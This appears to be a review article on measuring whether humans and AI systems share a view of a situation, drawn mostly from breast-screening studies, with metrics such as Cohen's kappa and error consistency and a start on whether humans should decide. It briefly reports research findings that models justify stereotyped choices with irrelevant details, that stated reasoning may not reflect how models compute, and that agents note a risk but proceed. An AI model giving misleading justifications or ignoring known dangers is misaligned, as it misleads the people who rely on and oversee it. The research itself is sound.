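# When humans and AI disagree about what is happening: measuring shared understanding and resolving conflicts

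## What it means for a person and an AI to disagree about a situation

A person and an AI system disagree when they work on the same case and reach different judgments about what is true or what to do. A doctor and a diagnostic program may differ over whether a scan shows a tumour, a pilot and a collision-avoidance system over whether the aircraft should climb, or a judge and a risk-scoring tool over whether a defendant will return to court. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study how to tell whether the two parties share a view of the situation, and whose view should prevail when they do not. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, use "disagree" for cases in which the system's output differs from the clinician's preferred course of action. Used this way, the word need not imply that software holds beliefs.

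Suppose a woman has a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. The radiologist reads the scan as normal. AI software then circles a small dense patch in the left breast.

Radiologists and AI software sometimes disagree in routine breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 German screening sites where radiologists could choose to work with an AI "safety net". The radiologist first reads the scan unaided. If the radiologist calls it unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspect region. Among 260,739 women screened with AI support, the alert appeared for 2,233. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists more often found a scan suspicious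 when the software had tagged it as normal, but these disagreements led to far fewer cancer diagnoses. They sent 8,032 such scans to a consensus conference, and 20 of the women turned out to have cancer. For the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, it is hard to tell whether the radiologist or the software was right, since a woman whose scan counts as normal does not usually get a biopsy.

### Four sources of disagreement

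The simplest explanation of the circle is that the software lacked information the radiologist had. Perhaps a surgeon removed a lump from that breast six years ago. The radiologist can see from the earlier scans that the patch is a scar that has not changed since, and moves on. The commercial system tested in Seoul in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did not use earlier examinations or any clinical information. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) shows the kind of error that can result. At Johns Hopkins, a different product circled biopsy clips and a scar that had stayed stable across earlier examinations. Among women without cancer, it gave its top risk rating to 5.9% of those with earlier surgery and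 2.7% of those with no history of surgery or clips.

A person and an AI can look at the same image and weigh its contents differently. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) tested this by giving ten radiologists and a set of neural networks the same 720 mammography exams, blurred to varying degrees to remove fine detail. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, the blurring made the networks' judgments worse but did not affect the radiologists'. The networks had evidently relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored, and Makino and colleagues considered that detail spurious. For microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, they left open whether the extra detail the networks used was noise or a real sign of disease that radiologists do not yet use.

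A person and an AI can also disagree because they sort their evidence into different categories. The radiologists in Seoul graded scans on a standard five-step scale, on which step 3 means the patient should be checked again after a short interval. The software gave each scan a score from 0 to 100, with anything above 10 counted as positive, and had no category for follow-up. To compare the two, Jung and colleagues had to decide whether to count a 3 as positive. They did so unless the finding had stayed unchanged through two six-month checks. Some of the disagreement measured in any such study therefore depends on how the researchers translated one scheme into the other.

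A person and an AI can also agree about the facts but differ over what to do because their recommendations serve different aims. The cut-off of 10 corresponded to catching about 90% of cancers in the data the vendor used to tune the system, and choosing it meant deciding how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found. A radiologist who worries more about needless recalls could agree with the software's assessment of the patch and still not call the woman back. Pozzi and colleagues give a starker, hypothetical case, in which a 75-year-old patient has a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The system recommends full-dose blood thinners and the doctor recommends close monitoring, though they agree about the scan. Both recommendations are cautious, but the first is meant to guard against the clot and the second against a haemorrhage.

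Real disagreements probably mix these sources more often than not, and other people classify them differently. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that used language models to trace disputes about AI risk back to their premises, distinguishes factual, forecast, causal, definitional and evaluative disagreements. It also includes a test that applies well here, which is whether settling one point would resolve the rest of the disagreement. With a scan, one can sometimes run this test directly by giving the earlier images to a system that can use them. If the circle disappears, missing data was the source of the disagreement; otherwise, the source lies elsewhere.

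### Divergence and representational misalignment

Psychologists have mostly measured disagreement as a distance between answers. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, call this distance divergence and argue that it captures only half of the matter. For a claim C, such as "this patch is cancer", the divergence between a radiologist R and an AI system A is

|P_R(C) − P_A(C)|,

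the gap between the probabilities they assign. If the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 2% and the system puts it at 40%, the divergence is 0.38.

Their other dimension is representational misalignment, a difference in how two parties organise the situation in their minds or internal states. This difference affects which things each party judges to be similar, so researchers usually estimate it by collecting both parties' similarity judgments over many pairs of items and comparing them. Two people whose private sensations of colour differed completely would still count as aligned if both judged red to be more similar to purple than to green.

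Two parties can agree on one dimension and disagree on the other, as Oktar and colleagues illustrate with astronomy in Galileo's time. Early Sun-centred and Earth-centred models described very different arrangements of the heavens but gave nearly the same predictions of where the planets would appear from Earth. Someone who compared Galileo with Pope Urban VIII only on questions such as the date of the next eclipse would have concluded that they agreed.

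Vaccine mandates are an example of the opposite case. Two people may both believe that vaccines come out of scientific research, but only one favours a mandate, because only one trusts the research. They look aligned as long as nobody asks about trust. This is a weakness of the concept in practice, because any measurement of misalignment covers only part of what a party has in mind and may miss the difference that matters.

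In medical imaging, an AI model can encode information about disease without grouping images the way radiologists do. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, showed two radiologists a reference chest X-ray and asked which of two others was clinically more similar to it. No AI model matched their choices significantly better than chance when similarity was measured by the distances between images in its internal space. Yet a simple linear mapping carried classifiers for 14 chest findings from one model to another with almost no loss of accuracy, even though the models shared few nearest neighbours.

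*ReXVQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. AI models with accuracy close to that of radiologists agreed with them only moderately on individual cases, while the radiologists agreed strongly with one another. The models may reach diagnoses differently from radiologists, or their answers may vary randomly, and agreement figures alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

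A single exchange can reveal a divergence, but detecting misalignment takes a series of judgments. Oktar and colleagues therefore warn about training language models on human ratings. This training pulls a model's answers towards those of the raters, but it may not change the underlying associations, and it can remove the differences that might have revealed them. They cite an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which models had to name the culprit in ambiguous crime stories. The models consistently picked the suspect from the stereotyped group, then justified the choice with irrelevant details of the story.

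### Why more data can fail to help

The natural way to resolve a disagreement is to give both sides the same facts. In the scar example, sharing the earlier scans removes the reason for the disagreement. Sharing facts works much less well when the parties interpret them through different models.

Astronomers with Earth-centred and Sun-centred models all knew that the stars look the same size all year. The Earth-centred model predicts this because the stars are always equally far away, and the Sun-centred model predicts it too if the stars are so distant that the Earth's movement makes no visible difference. Each side took the observation as confirmation of its own model. In a draft of their paper, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) described the astronomers as polarised by the shared data, but in the published version they wrote of entrenchment. Entrenchment seems the better word, because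 an observation that both models predict equally well gives neither side a reason to change its view. The gap grows only if each side also counts the observation as evidence for its own model.

Shared data can widen a gap when the parties disagree about what the data indicate. Oktar and colleagues describe two people who hear the same source, where one thinks its statements tend to be true and the other thinks they tend to be false. In an invented example, both start at 50% on some claim, and the source asserts it. One listener thinks the source is four times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false, and the other thinks the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, they move to 80% and 20%. A second independent assertion takes them to about 94% and 6%, even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

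An AI's flag is testimony of this kind. A radiologist who has watched the software circle one scar after another will give little weight to a circle on an old surgical site, and more flags from the same software will not change that. The Johns Hopkins figures that Ambinder and colleagues report partly support discounting these flags. Among women with a top risk rating, 13.6% of those with no surgery or clips had cancer, compared with only 5.5% of those with earlier surgery.

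An observation helps when the two models predict different results for it, as they did for the cycle of Venus in astronomy. For the patch in the left breast, that observation might be an ultrasound, which in one of the Johns Hopkins cases showed that the spot the software had marked was a gel-based biopsy clip. When the parties have different aims, another image won't settle the disagreement, and somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found.

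### Agreement can be shared error

On a yes-or-no question, a person and an AI can agree and be right, agree and be wrong, or disagree, with either the person or the AI right. All four outcomes occurred in Jung and colleagues' study of 454 women with a proven cancer in the second breast.

| | AI flagged the cancer | AI missed the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist found it** | 205: agreement, both right | 38: disagreement, radiologist right |
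| **Radiologist missed it** | 66: disagreement, AI right | 145: agreement, both wrong |

The radiologists and the software agreed in 350 cases, and both were wrong in 145 of these, about two in five. A rule that required a second look only after a disagreement would have flagged the 104 disagreements but none of the 145 shared misses. Shared misses would make up a far smaller proportion of agreements in ordinary screening, where most women have no cancer and most agreement on "normal" is correct, but they still occur. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, examined 1,812 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a normal result. The AI system had rated the scans for 625 of them among the 70% least suspicious.

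When an AI agrees with a doctor's wrong diagnosis, it strengthens the doctor's belief and removes the prompt to look again. Rosenbacke and colleagues, cited by Pozzi and colleagues, call this "false confirmation". Agreement is weaker evidence when the doctor and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, and an AI trained on expert clinicians' judgments may well make the same mistakes they do. But van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, found that the cancers an AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for those human readers missed. The comparison included only 26 cancers, all chosen because the AI and a reader had disagreed, so it is only weak evidence that AI and human readers tend to miss different cancers.

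The four boxes also oversimplify. At Johns Hopkins, 18 women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of a normal reading. The software had given 10 of the 18 scans an intermediate or elevated risk score. In 7 of those 10, it had marked a different part of the breast from where the cancer appeared, yet the scores alone make all 10 look like disagreements in which the AI was right.

### Who should prevail

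The question is urgent now because AI systems match or outperform specialists on a growing number of tasks, while people usually keep the formal authority to decide. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can only outperform a physician by disagreeing with the physician, and that physicians do not know what to do with advice that contradicts them. Professional bodies such as the American College of Physicians want AI to stay in a supporting role. However, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), an epocrates summary of a recent medical journal article, raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes makes the result less accurate.

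There are five main answers to whose view should win. The first leaves the decision with the human, who may treat the AI's output as advice and reject it. The second gives the decision to whichever party knows more about the case, even if that is the AI. The third, arbitration, passes both judgments to another judge. The fourth is an agreement protocol, in which both parties exchange estimates and revise them until they are close enough. The fifth leaves some disagreements open, on the grounds that a forced verdict can hide real uncertainty about the patient.

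## How to measure whether they share a view

The simplest measure of a shared view is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which the human and the AI give the same answer. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system read the same 100 mammograms. Each flags 20 as suspicious, but only 10 scans are flagged by both. They agree on those 10 and on the 70 that neither flagged, so the agreement rate is 80%.

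Most of that agreement could have come about by luck. Two parties who each flagged a random fifth of the scans would both flag 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2) and both pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

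A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. On the scale researchers usually cite, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect, so this pair falls just short of moderate.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, as "normal" is in screening. If each party flags 10 of 1,000 scans and only 2 of those are the same, they agree on 98.4% of the scans, but kappa is 0.19. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses kappa to compare the labels two AI models gave to research papers, also reports an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays stable when one label dominates. For the 1,000 scans, AC1 is 0.98.

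Both figures are correct. AC1 is high because the AI and the radiologist rarely disagree, and kappa is low because they both flagged only 2 of the 18 scans that at least one of them flagged. Kappa matters more to someone who wants to know whether the AI picks out the same patients as the radiologist. It is safest to print the four underlying counts next to either statistic.

Kappa is also a coarse measure for comparing an AI with experts. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025), the kappas between the language model DeepSeek-V3 and individual medical experts overlapped completely with the kappas between pairs of experts. The paper treats this overlap as a sign that kappa lacks resolution, rather than as evidence that the model agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. Part of the reason is that kappa counts only the first-ranked diagnosis, so an expert whose second choice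 was the model's first choice scores the same as one who never considered it.

### Whether they fail on the same cases

Kappa can be high between two parties who are both usually wrong, because it compares their answers with each other and not with the truth. Error consistency applies kappa to whether each party was right or wrong on each case. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare people with image-recognition networks. Both get most images right, so most of the evidence about how they work comes from their few errors.

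In Jung and colleagues' data on 454 women with a second breast cancer, the radiologists found 243 of the cancers and the software found 271. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 85 cancers, but both missed 145. Error consistency is about 0.54, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.61.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove that when two parties are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share of cases in which one would have to copy the other's success or failure, while performing independently on the rest, to produce the observed pattern. In Seoul, the software and the radiologist were close enough in accuracy for this to hold approximately. The software behaved as if it copied the radiologist's success or failure for a little over half of the women.

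In general image recognition, AI models tend to fail on different cases from people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistencies between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models and humans. In *HumanVQA* (2026), 20 models answered questions about pictures, and the best reached about 0.4 with the human consensus. With unlimited time, each person agreed with the others at 0.51 or 0.63, depending on whether they saw the question before the picture. When they saw the picture only briefly, agreement dropped below 0.4. Agreement also varies between pairs of people. The ten observers in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) averaged 0.489 with one another, but single pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A score of 0.4 between a doctor and an AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what two doctors score on the same cases.

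Klein and colleagues describe two more weaknesses of error consistency. First, it is noisy. Even with 400 trials, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed well-known comparisons, the gap between humans and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models did not. Second, it depends on accuracy. If one party never makes a mistake, the score is zero whatever the other does, and a large difference in accuracy limits how high the score can be. An AI that becomes far more accurate than its users will therefore score as less like them, even if it still finds the same cases hard. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing test cases that people get right about half the time, which removes this dependence on accuracy.

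### Who was right when they disagreed

The most useful breakdown for deciding whom to believe counts who was right in only the cases where the human and the AI disagreed. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, with 17 radiologists in Singapore who each read 500 mammograms with and without AI help. Biopsies or two years of follow-up showed which readings were correct.

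| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 84.1% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| Number of disagreements | 319 | 380 | 838 |
| AI right | 174 (55%) | 238 (63%) | 560 (67%) |
| Only the AI flagged the scan: AI right | 157 of 236 | 215 of 297 | 502 of 683 |
| Only the radiologist flagged it: radiologist right | 66 of 83 | 60 of 83 | 97 of 155 |

The agreement rates barely differ between the groups, but the AI was right in about half of its disagreements with consultants and two-thirds of its disagreements with junior residents. In all three groups, whichever party had flagged the scan was usually right, a pattern that is visible in the last two rows but not in the totals. Believing whoever saw a cancer would have been right more often than always believing the AI or always believing the radiologist.

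That rule would not work in ordinary screening. Half of the Singapore women had cancer, so a lone flag had a good chance of being correct. In the German screening programme, fewer than one alert in ten led to a cancer diagnosis. Who tends to be right in a disagreement depends on how common the disease is, so such a percentage from one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

It also matters whether the radiologist answered before or after seeing the software's output. The Singapore counts appear to cover disagreements that remained afterward, because they imply the same software accuracy in all three groups only when combined with the readings radiologists made with AI help. The table therefore omits disagreements that ended because the radiologist deferred to the software, rightly or wrongly.

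In other studies, the humans were usually right when they disagreed with the AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, five or more radiologists contradicted the software on 86 occasions and were right on 76 of them. This choice of cases favours the humans, since a majority of radiologists is usually more reliable than one. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the software and the radiologists' reports differed on 546 of 650 scans, and a thoracic radiologist who reviewed the differences sided with the report in all but two. The result may reflect poor software, but it also depends on the standard of truth, which was another radiologist's judgement rather than a biopsy. A difference in the size or location of a nodule also counted as a disagreement.

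### Differences in stated probability

Yes-or-no answers don't show how sure each party was. A radiologist's probability estimate of 45% and an AI's of 55% may fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, just as estimates of 2% and 98% may. The gap between the two stated probabilities, called divergence, distinguishes these cases, but it is meaningful only if both parties' numbers mean the same thing.

A person's probability and an AI system's often can't be compared directly, because they assume different base rates. Suppose a developer tuned a system on a collection of scans, half of which showed cancer, and it gives a new scan 40%. In that collection, 40 of every 100 scans with that score showed cancer. This is below the collection's 50% base rate, so the image is slight evidence against cancer. In a clinic where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, Bayes' rule turns the same evidence into a probability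 of about 0.4%. A radiologist who puts the chance at 2% therefore appears to be 38 points below the system, but her estimate is about five times as high as the system's once it is adjusted for the clinic.

*Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems* (Kejriwal, 2026) sorts such mismatches into four quadrants by whether the uncertainty belongs to a human or a machine and whether that party communicates it or keeps it internal.

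| | Internal | Communicated |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | A degree of belief, or Bayesian credence | Hedged words, such as "probably benign" |
| **Machine** | Frequentist risk: the expected error, learned by minimising mistakes on training data | Hedged wording, shaped by training on what human raters prefer |

Kejriwal is concerned with how people interpret a machine's words. If a chatbot writes that a lump is "probably benign", the reader assumes it is reporting how strongly it believes this after thinking about causes. According to Kejriwal, the wording instead reflects what training rewarded and penalised. Someone who compares the radiologist's private 2% with the chatbot's "probably" is comparing opposite corners of the table.

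The table helps spot this mistake, but it draws the contrast between humans and machines too sharply. Radiologists also choose their words for an audience, for instance when they fear a lawsuit. And the difference between a credence and a learned risk matters less once outcomes are known, because we can then test all four quadrants the same way, by collecting every case in which a party said "40%" or "probably benign" and counting how many were cancers. This tests calibration, which varies greatly among AI systems. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 18 AI systems on choosing an agent's next action and found calibration errors from 2.6% to 26.6%.

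Calibration and a shared view are separate goals. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) compares models' uncertainty with the spread of people's answers in surveys, and notes that calibration may be the wrong target for this comparison, since people can be completely certain and wrong. A model that matched human uncertainty perfectly would also be overconfident wherever people are.

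Even two calibrated parties can mean different things by the same number. One radiologist may say 50% because the image is blurred, and another because the earlier scans are missing. The probability alone does not show the reason, which determines whether to take a better image or request the earlier scans.

### Representational similarity analysis

The methods so far compare answers. Representational similarity analysis instead compares how two parties organise the things they are judging. Neuroscientists developed it to compare patterns of brain activity, and it takes four steps.

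1. Choose a set of items that covers the situations of interest.
2. Obtain a similarity score for every pair of items from each party. A person can rate the pairs. For an AI, researchers either ask for ratings or measure the distances between its internal activations for each item.
3. Arrange each party's scores in the same order.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two lists. A high correlation means that the parties find the same things alike.

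Take a person and a driving system that both look at pictures of road users.

| Pair | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and pedestrian | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Cyclist and car | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrian and car | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both lists average 0.43. Subtracting that average from both scores in each pair, multiplying the two results and adding up the products gives about 0.017. Dividing by 0.226, which reflects how much the scores vary within each list, gives a correlation of about 0.07. The person seems to group the cyclist with the pedestrian, perhaps as someone a collision would injure, and the AI seems to group the cyclist with the car, perhaps as something on wheels that keeps to the road. Both might label every picture correctly, but the difference would matter when a cyclist gets off and walks across a zebra crossing, because the person would expect the cyclist to behave like a pedestrian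 and the AI might not.

The correlation of 0.07 is not very reliable here because three pairs are far too few. Correlating the rank order of the pairs instead of the raw scores, which is also common practice, raises it to 0.5. The method's main drawback is that the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items, so 50 pictures give 1,225 pairs. *TUX* (2026) scores each human-AI pair differently. The person and the agent each place items in relation to a shared set of headings, and a "Tacit Understanding Index" measures how similar their placements are.

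This comparison also needs a human baseline. Oktar and colleagues cite a study by Marti and colleagues, which estimated that there are 10 to 30 variants of even simple concepts, such as those for common animals, across the population, and found that people wrongly assume others share theirs. They also cite evidence that these differences predict when communication will fail, and that training an image model on human labels can make its answers more accurate but its similarity structure less human. Greater accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a model organises concepts as people do, which is consistent with the chest X-ray results of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues.

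Representational similarity analysis measures the categories that the parties bring to a scene, but not what each of them currently believes is there. This limitation matters in fast-moving work. Two drivers may categorise road users in exactly the same way, but if only one has noticed a cyclist, the other may hit them.

### Pausing the task to ask what is happening

Human-factors researchers use "situation awareness" to mean a person's current picture of events. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) quotes her definition of shared situation awareness as the degree to which team members have the same awareness of what they all need to know. If a pilot and a navigator both need to know the altitude but only one needs to know the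 cabin temperature, only the altitude counts toward their shared situation awareness.

The standard probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter pauses the task without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions with known answers. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) gives an example from a simulated control task. After each trial, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each of Endsley's levels, drawn at random from a bank of 91. A perception question might be whether a certain pump is on. A comprehension question might be whether the fuel in a tank is rising or falling, which requires knowing the state of several pumps and how they interact.

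One can measure shared awareness by asking both parties the same questions and comparing their answers with the truth and with each other. Suppose a pilot gets 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions right, an AI gets 8 right, and both are right on 6. Then both are wrong on one question, and since the questions are yes-or-no, they gave the same wrong answer. So they agree on 7 questions, but one of those is a shared error, which is dangerous because neither party has any reason to raise it.

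In practice, researchers have mostly questioned the humans. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people play a surveillance game with an aircraft that followed a rule-based AI policy. Some first read a six-page document about the AI, some did a training round with it, and the rest did neither. During the game, each participant answered 48 questions about where the two aircraft were and how much damage they had taken. The groups scored about the same, but the people who had read about the AI or trained with it sent it to inspect weapons more often, a task it could survive better than they could. The questions about positions and damage did not reveal what these participants had learned about their teammate.

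Measuring whether a human and an AI share a view requires a measure of their shared mental model, the longer-lasting knowledge that team members hold in common. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides this knowledge into a task model of goals and procedures and a team model of roles and expectations. Bowers and colleagues tested part of the team model with a three-question quiz on what the AI would do in a given scene. The two prepared groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the others 1.50, but this difference could easily be chance, and three questions are too few to settle whether it is real.

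Researchers have used such scores for longer with human teams. *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements* measured how similarly the members of 29 hospital trauma teams answered questions about their teamwork. Overall similarity rose from about 71% before training to 77% or 78% afterward. Before training, similarity was about 80% on communication but only about 62% on who was responsible for which task, a gap that the overall score doesn't show. Team members who all give the same wrong answer also score as in full agreement, so finding shared mistakes requires checking the answers against the correct procedure.

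Recent reviews agree that shared awareness matters but offer few measurements of it on the AI's side. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports that team performance and situation awareness are closely correlated in emergency-response simulations, and that adding an AI teammate does not automatically improve results. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* links incomplete or conflicting mental models to errors in delegating work. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) notes that researchers have studied how agents calibrate their picture of humans less than how humans calibrate their trust in agents. Most of this evidence is correlational, so good teams may score well on both awareness and performance without one causing the other.

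*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that team members do not need identical knowledge, only enough understanding of their differences to coordinate. It adds that understanding changes over time. For example, an AI agent can keep following an unchanged plan in a shared folder after its human colleagues have stopped regarding it as current. Questions asked only at the start of a project will miss such changes, so it makes sense to repeat them before steps that are hard to undo.

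### Probing an AI's picture of events

SAGAT blanks the screen and has a person answer questions from memory, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI. A language-model agent usually works from a written log of everything it has seen, so it can consult the log when it answers. Taking the log away may remove what the test is meant to measure. Li and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed without the history wherever earlier observations mattered.

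In another respect an AI is easier to question than a person. Each question gives a person hints about what to watch for next, but an AI can answer every question from the same frozen state, without having seen the others. Li and colleagues used this to test agents in simulated households, text games, customer service and other settings. For each of 19,663 states, they asked which action to take next and separately asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked and what the agent was carrying. The simulators and databases supplied the correct answers.

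Whether a system knew the facts was a poor predictor of whether it would act correctly. In the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of the wrong actions came in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. When a system got at least one fact wrong, it still chose a correct action 62% to 70% of the time. A human supervisor who checked only whether the AI had the facts right would have failed to predict most of its wrong actions.

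The questions may have left out the fact that mattered, so these results do not prove that the systems understood the situation and then decided badly. Li and colleagues consider a set of questions good enough only if, whenever several states give the same answers, at least one action is correct in all of them. In a driving example, "Is the light green?" and "Is the road dry?" are not enough, because the right action also depends on whether somebody is crossing. In the simulated households, telling one of the systems its next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it facts added at most 5. An evaluator should therefore ask an AI what it is trying to do next as well as what it sees.

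Another approach is to read the AI's written reasoning. *AURA-Eval* (2026) starts from Endsley's levels and scores whether an agent's reasoning mentions a risk separately from whether its action is safe. This reveals cases where an agent notes a danger and proceeds anyway. Written reasoning is weaker evidence of what the agent failed to register because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model's stated reasons may not reflect the computation behind its answer.

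### Actual and perceived agreement

People can be wrong about whether they agree. Researchers can check by asking the radiologist to predict the AI's answer before seeing it. Perceived agreement is how often the radiologist's own answer matches that prediction, and actual agreement is how often it matches the answer the AI gives. If the radiologist expects the AI to agree on 95 of 100 scans and it agrees on only 80, at least 15 of the 20 disagreements will be unexpected.

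Self-ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), which covers people who supervise groups of robots, compares SAGAT with the most popular questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. People use the questionnaire to rate their own understanding, the demands on their attention and how much attention they had to spare. These ratings reflect how aware people felt, so someone who missed an event entirely has no reason to give a lower rating.

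*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) found that most people who helped design AI agents to represent their preferences rated their agent's quality quite differently from an independent survey-based check. The agents did best where people in general gave consistent answers and the agent's own user answered like the rest, but users saw only their own answers, so they could not know this. The paper warns against treating the survey as the truth, because some users may have moved towards the agent's position during the design process. If a person's view shifts to match the AI's, their later agreement is real but does not show whether the AI had captured the original view. A judgment must be recorded beforehand to show which of them moved.

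### Do matching answers hide different processes?

All these measures rely on behaviour or on patterns of activation. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that agreement in behaviour is misleading in principle. They describe large language models as systems for completing patterns in text, and argue that these differ from people at each of seven stages of judgment. In grounding, people start from the senses and models from text, and in parsing, people interpret situations while models split strings into fragments. The other differences concern experience, motivation, causal reasoning, the monitoring of one's own errors, and values. On this view, a model that gives the same answer as a doctor has not gone through the steps that tie the doctor's judgment to the world. They call the resulting condition "Epistemia",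 in which plausible language replaces evaluation, and say that it persists even when the answers are accurate.

Part of this claim is testable, and the evidence supports it fairly well. If two processes differ, their answers should diverge when the cases change, as they did in Makino and colleagues' experiment with blurred mammograms. The low error consistencies in image recognition also support the claim. Li and colleagues changed the written rules in some of their tasks and found that systems read the new rule correctly but acted on it in only 22% to 72% of cases. Testing these systems only under the familiar rules would have overestimated how well they could follow a supervisor's instructions.

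Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they write that language models "lack metacognition entirely" and cannot track their own reliability. A calibration error of 2.6% is hard to reconcile with that, at least if tracking reliability means being less confident when one is more likely to be wrong. Engineers can use calibrated probabilities to make a system abstain below a threshold, which weakens the contrast between humans who can withhold judgment and models that must always answer. If metacognition means something more than calibration, their claim doesn't help us predict which answers to trust.

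The best reply is Cabitza and Colombo's *Beyond Epistemia* (2026). They accept that fluent text can pass for knowledge, but they object to comparing a person who has a body, colleagues, institutions and a reputation to lose with a bare model, stripped of its instructions, its search tools and the people who check its output. They argue that much of the contrast comes from that choice. People on their own also confuse correlation with cause and misjudge how confident they should be, and science corrects for this with written records, replication and hostile reviewers. A telescope contributes to knowledge without seeing as an astronomer does, because astronomers know how to check it. Cabitza and Colombo would therefore assess the whole practice in which people question, verify and use the model's output.

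This reply seems right about what to evaluate, but differences in process still matter. A hospital that assesses the radiologist and the software together still needs to know on which patients both will fail, and their agreement on last year's patients may not reveal that. Differences in process can also help, because a second reader who works differently may catch what the first one misses. It therefore makes sense to test the pair on altered and unusual cases and give less weight to agreement on routine ones.

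### What to record

Most of these measures are impossible to reconstruct afterwards, because ordinary records contain only the final decision. A clinic, court or control room that wants to use them should log the following for each case:

- **Both judgments, made independently.** The person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, and any later revision goes in a separate field.
- **Probabilities as well as verdicts**, with the exact words used, the AI's raw score, the cut-off and the software version. When Li and colleagues reran one commercial system after five days, its choices matched the earlier ones in only 96.3% of 2,783 states.
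- **What each party had to go on**, such as earlier scans or a patient's history.
- **What the person expected the AI to conclude.**
- **The action each party recommended and its purpose**, so that a difference in aims does not pass for a difference about the facts.
- **What turned out to be true**, from a source independent of both parties, and for a random sample of the cases on which they agreed as well as for the disagreements.

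Similarity ratings and pause-and-question probes take too long to use on every case. It is more realistic to run them on a fixed set of a few dozen test cases and repeat this whenever the software or the staff change. The routine log also needs to accumulate enough cases before anyone draws conclusions from it. With 100 scans, the kappa of 0.38 from the opening example has a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.62, which ranges from barely better than chance to substantial agreement.

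## The view that the human should decide

When people work with AI, the person usually makes the final decision. A decision that goes against the AI's recommendation counts as an override. People can defend this arrangement without believing that humans are more accurate than machines, because they care about who can answer for a decision, what the person knows that the system does not, and what happens when a system keeps making the same mistake.

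### Why a person should have the last word

Supporters of human authority argue that a decision with serious consequences must be made by someone others can question and, if necessary, punish. A radiologist who misses a tumour may have to explain why, and can be ordered by a court to pay damages or lose their licence to a professional body's ruling. These measures don't work on software because it has no money or licence to lose.

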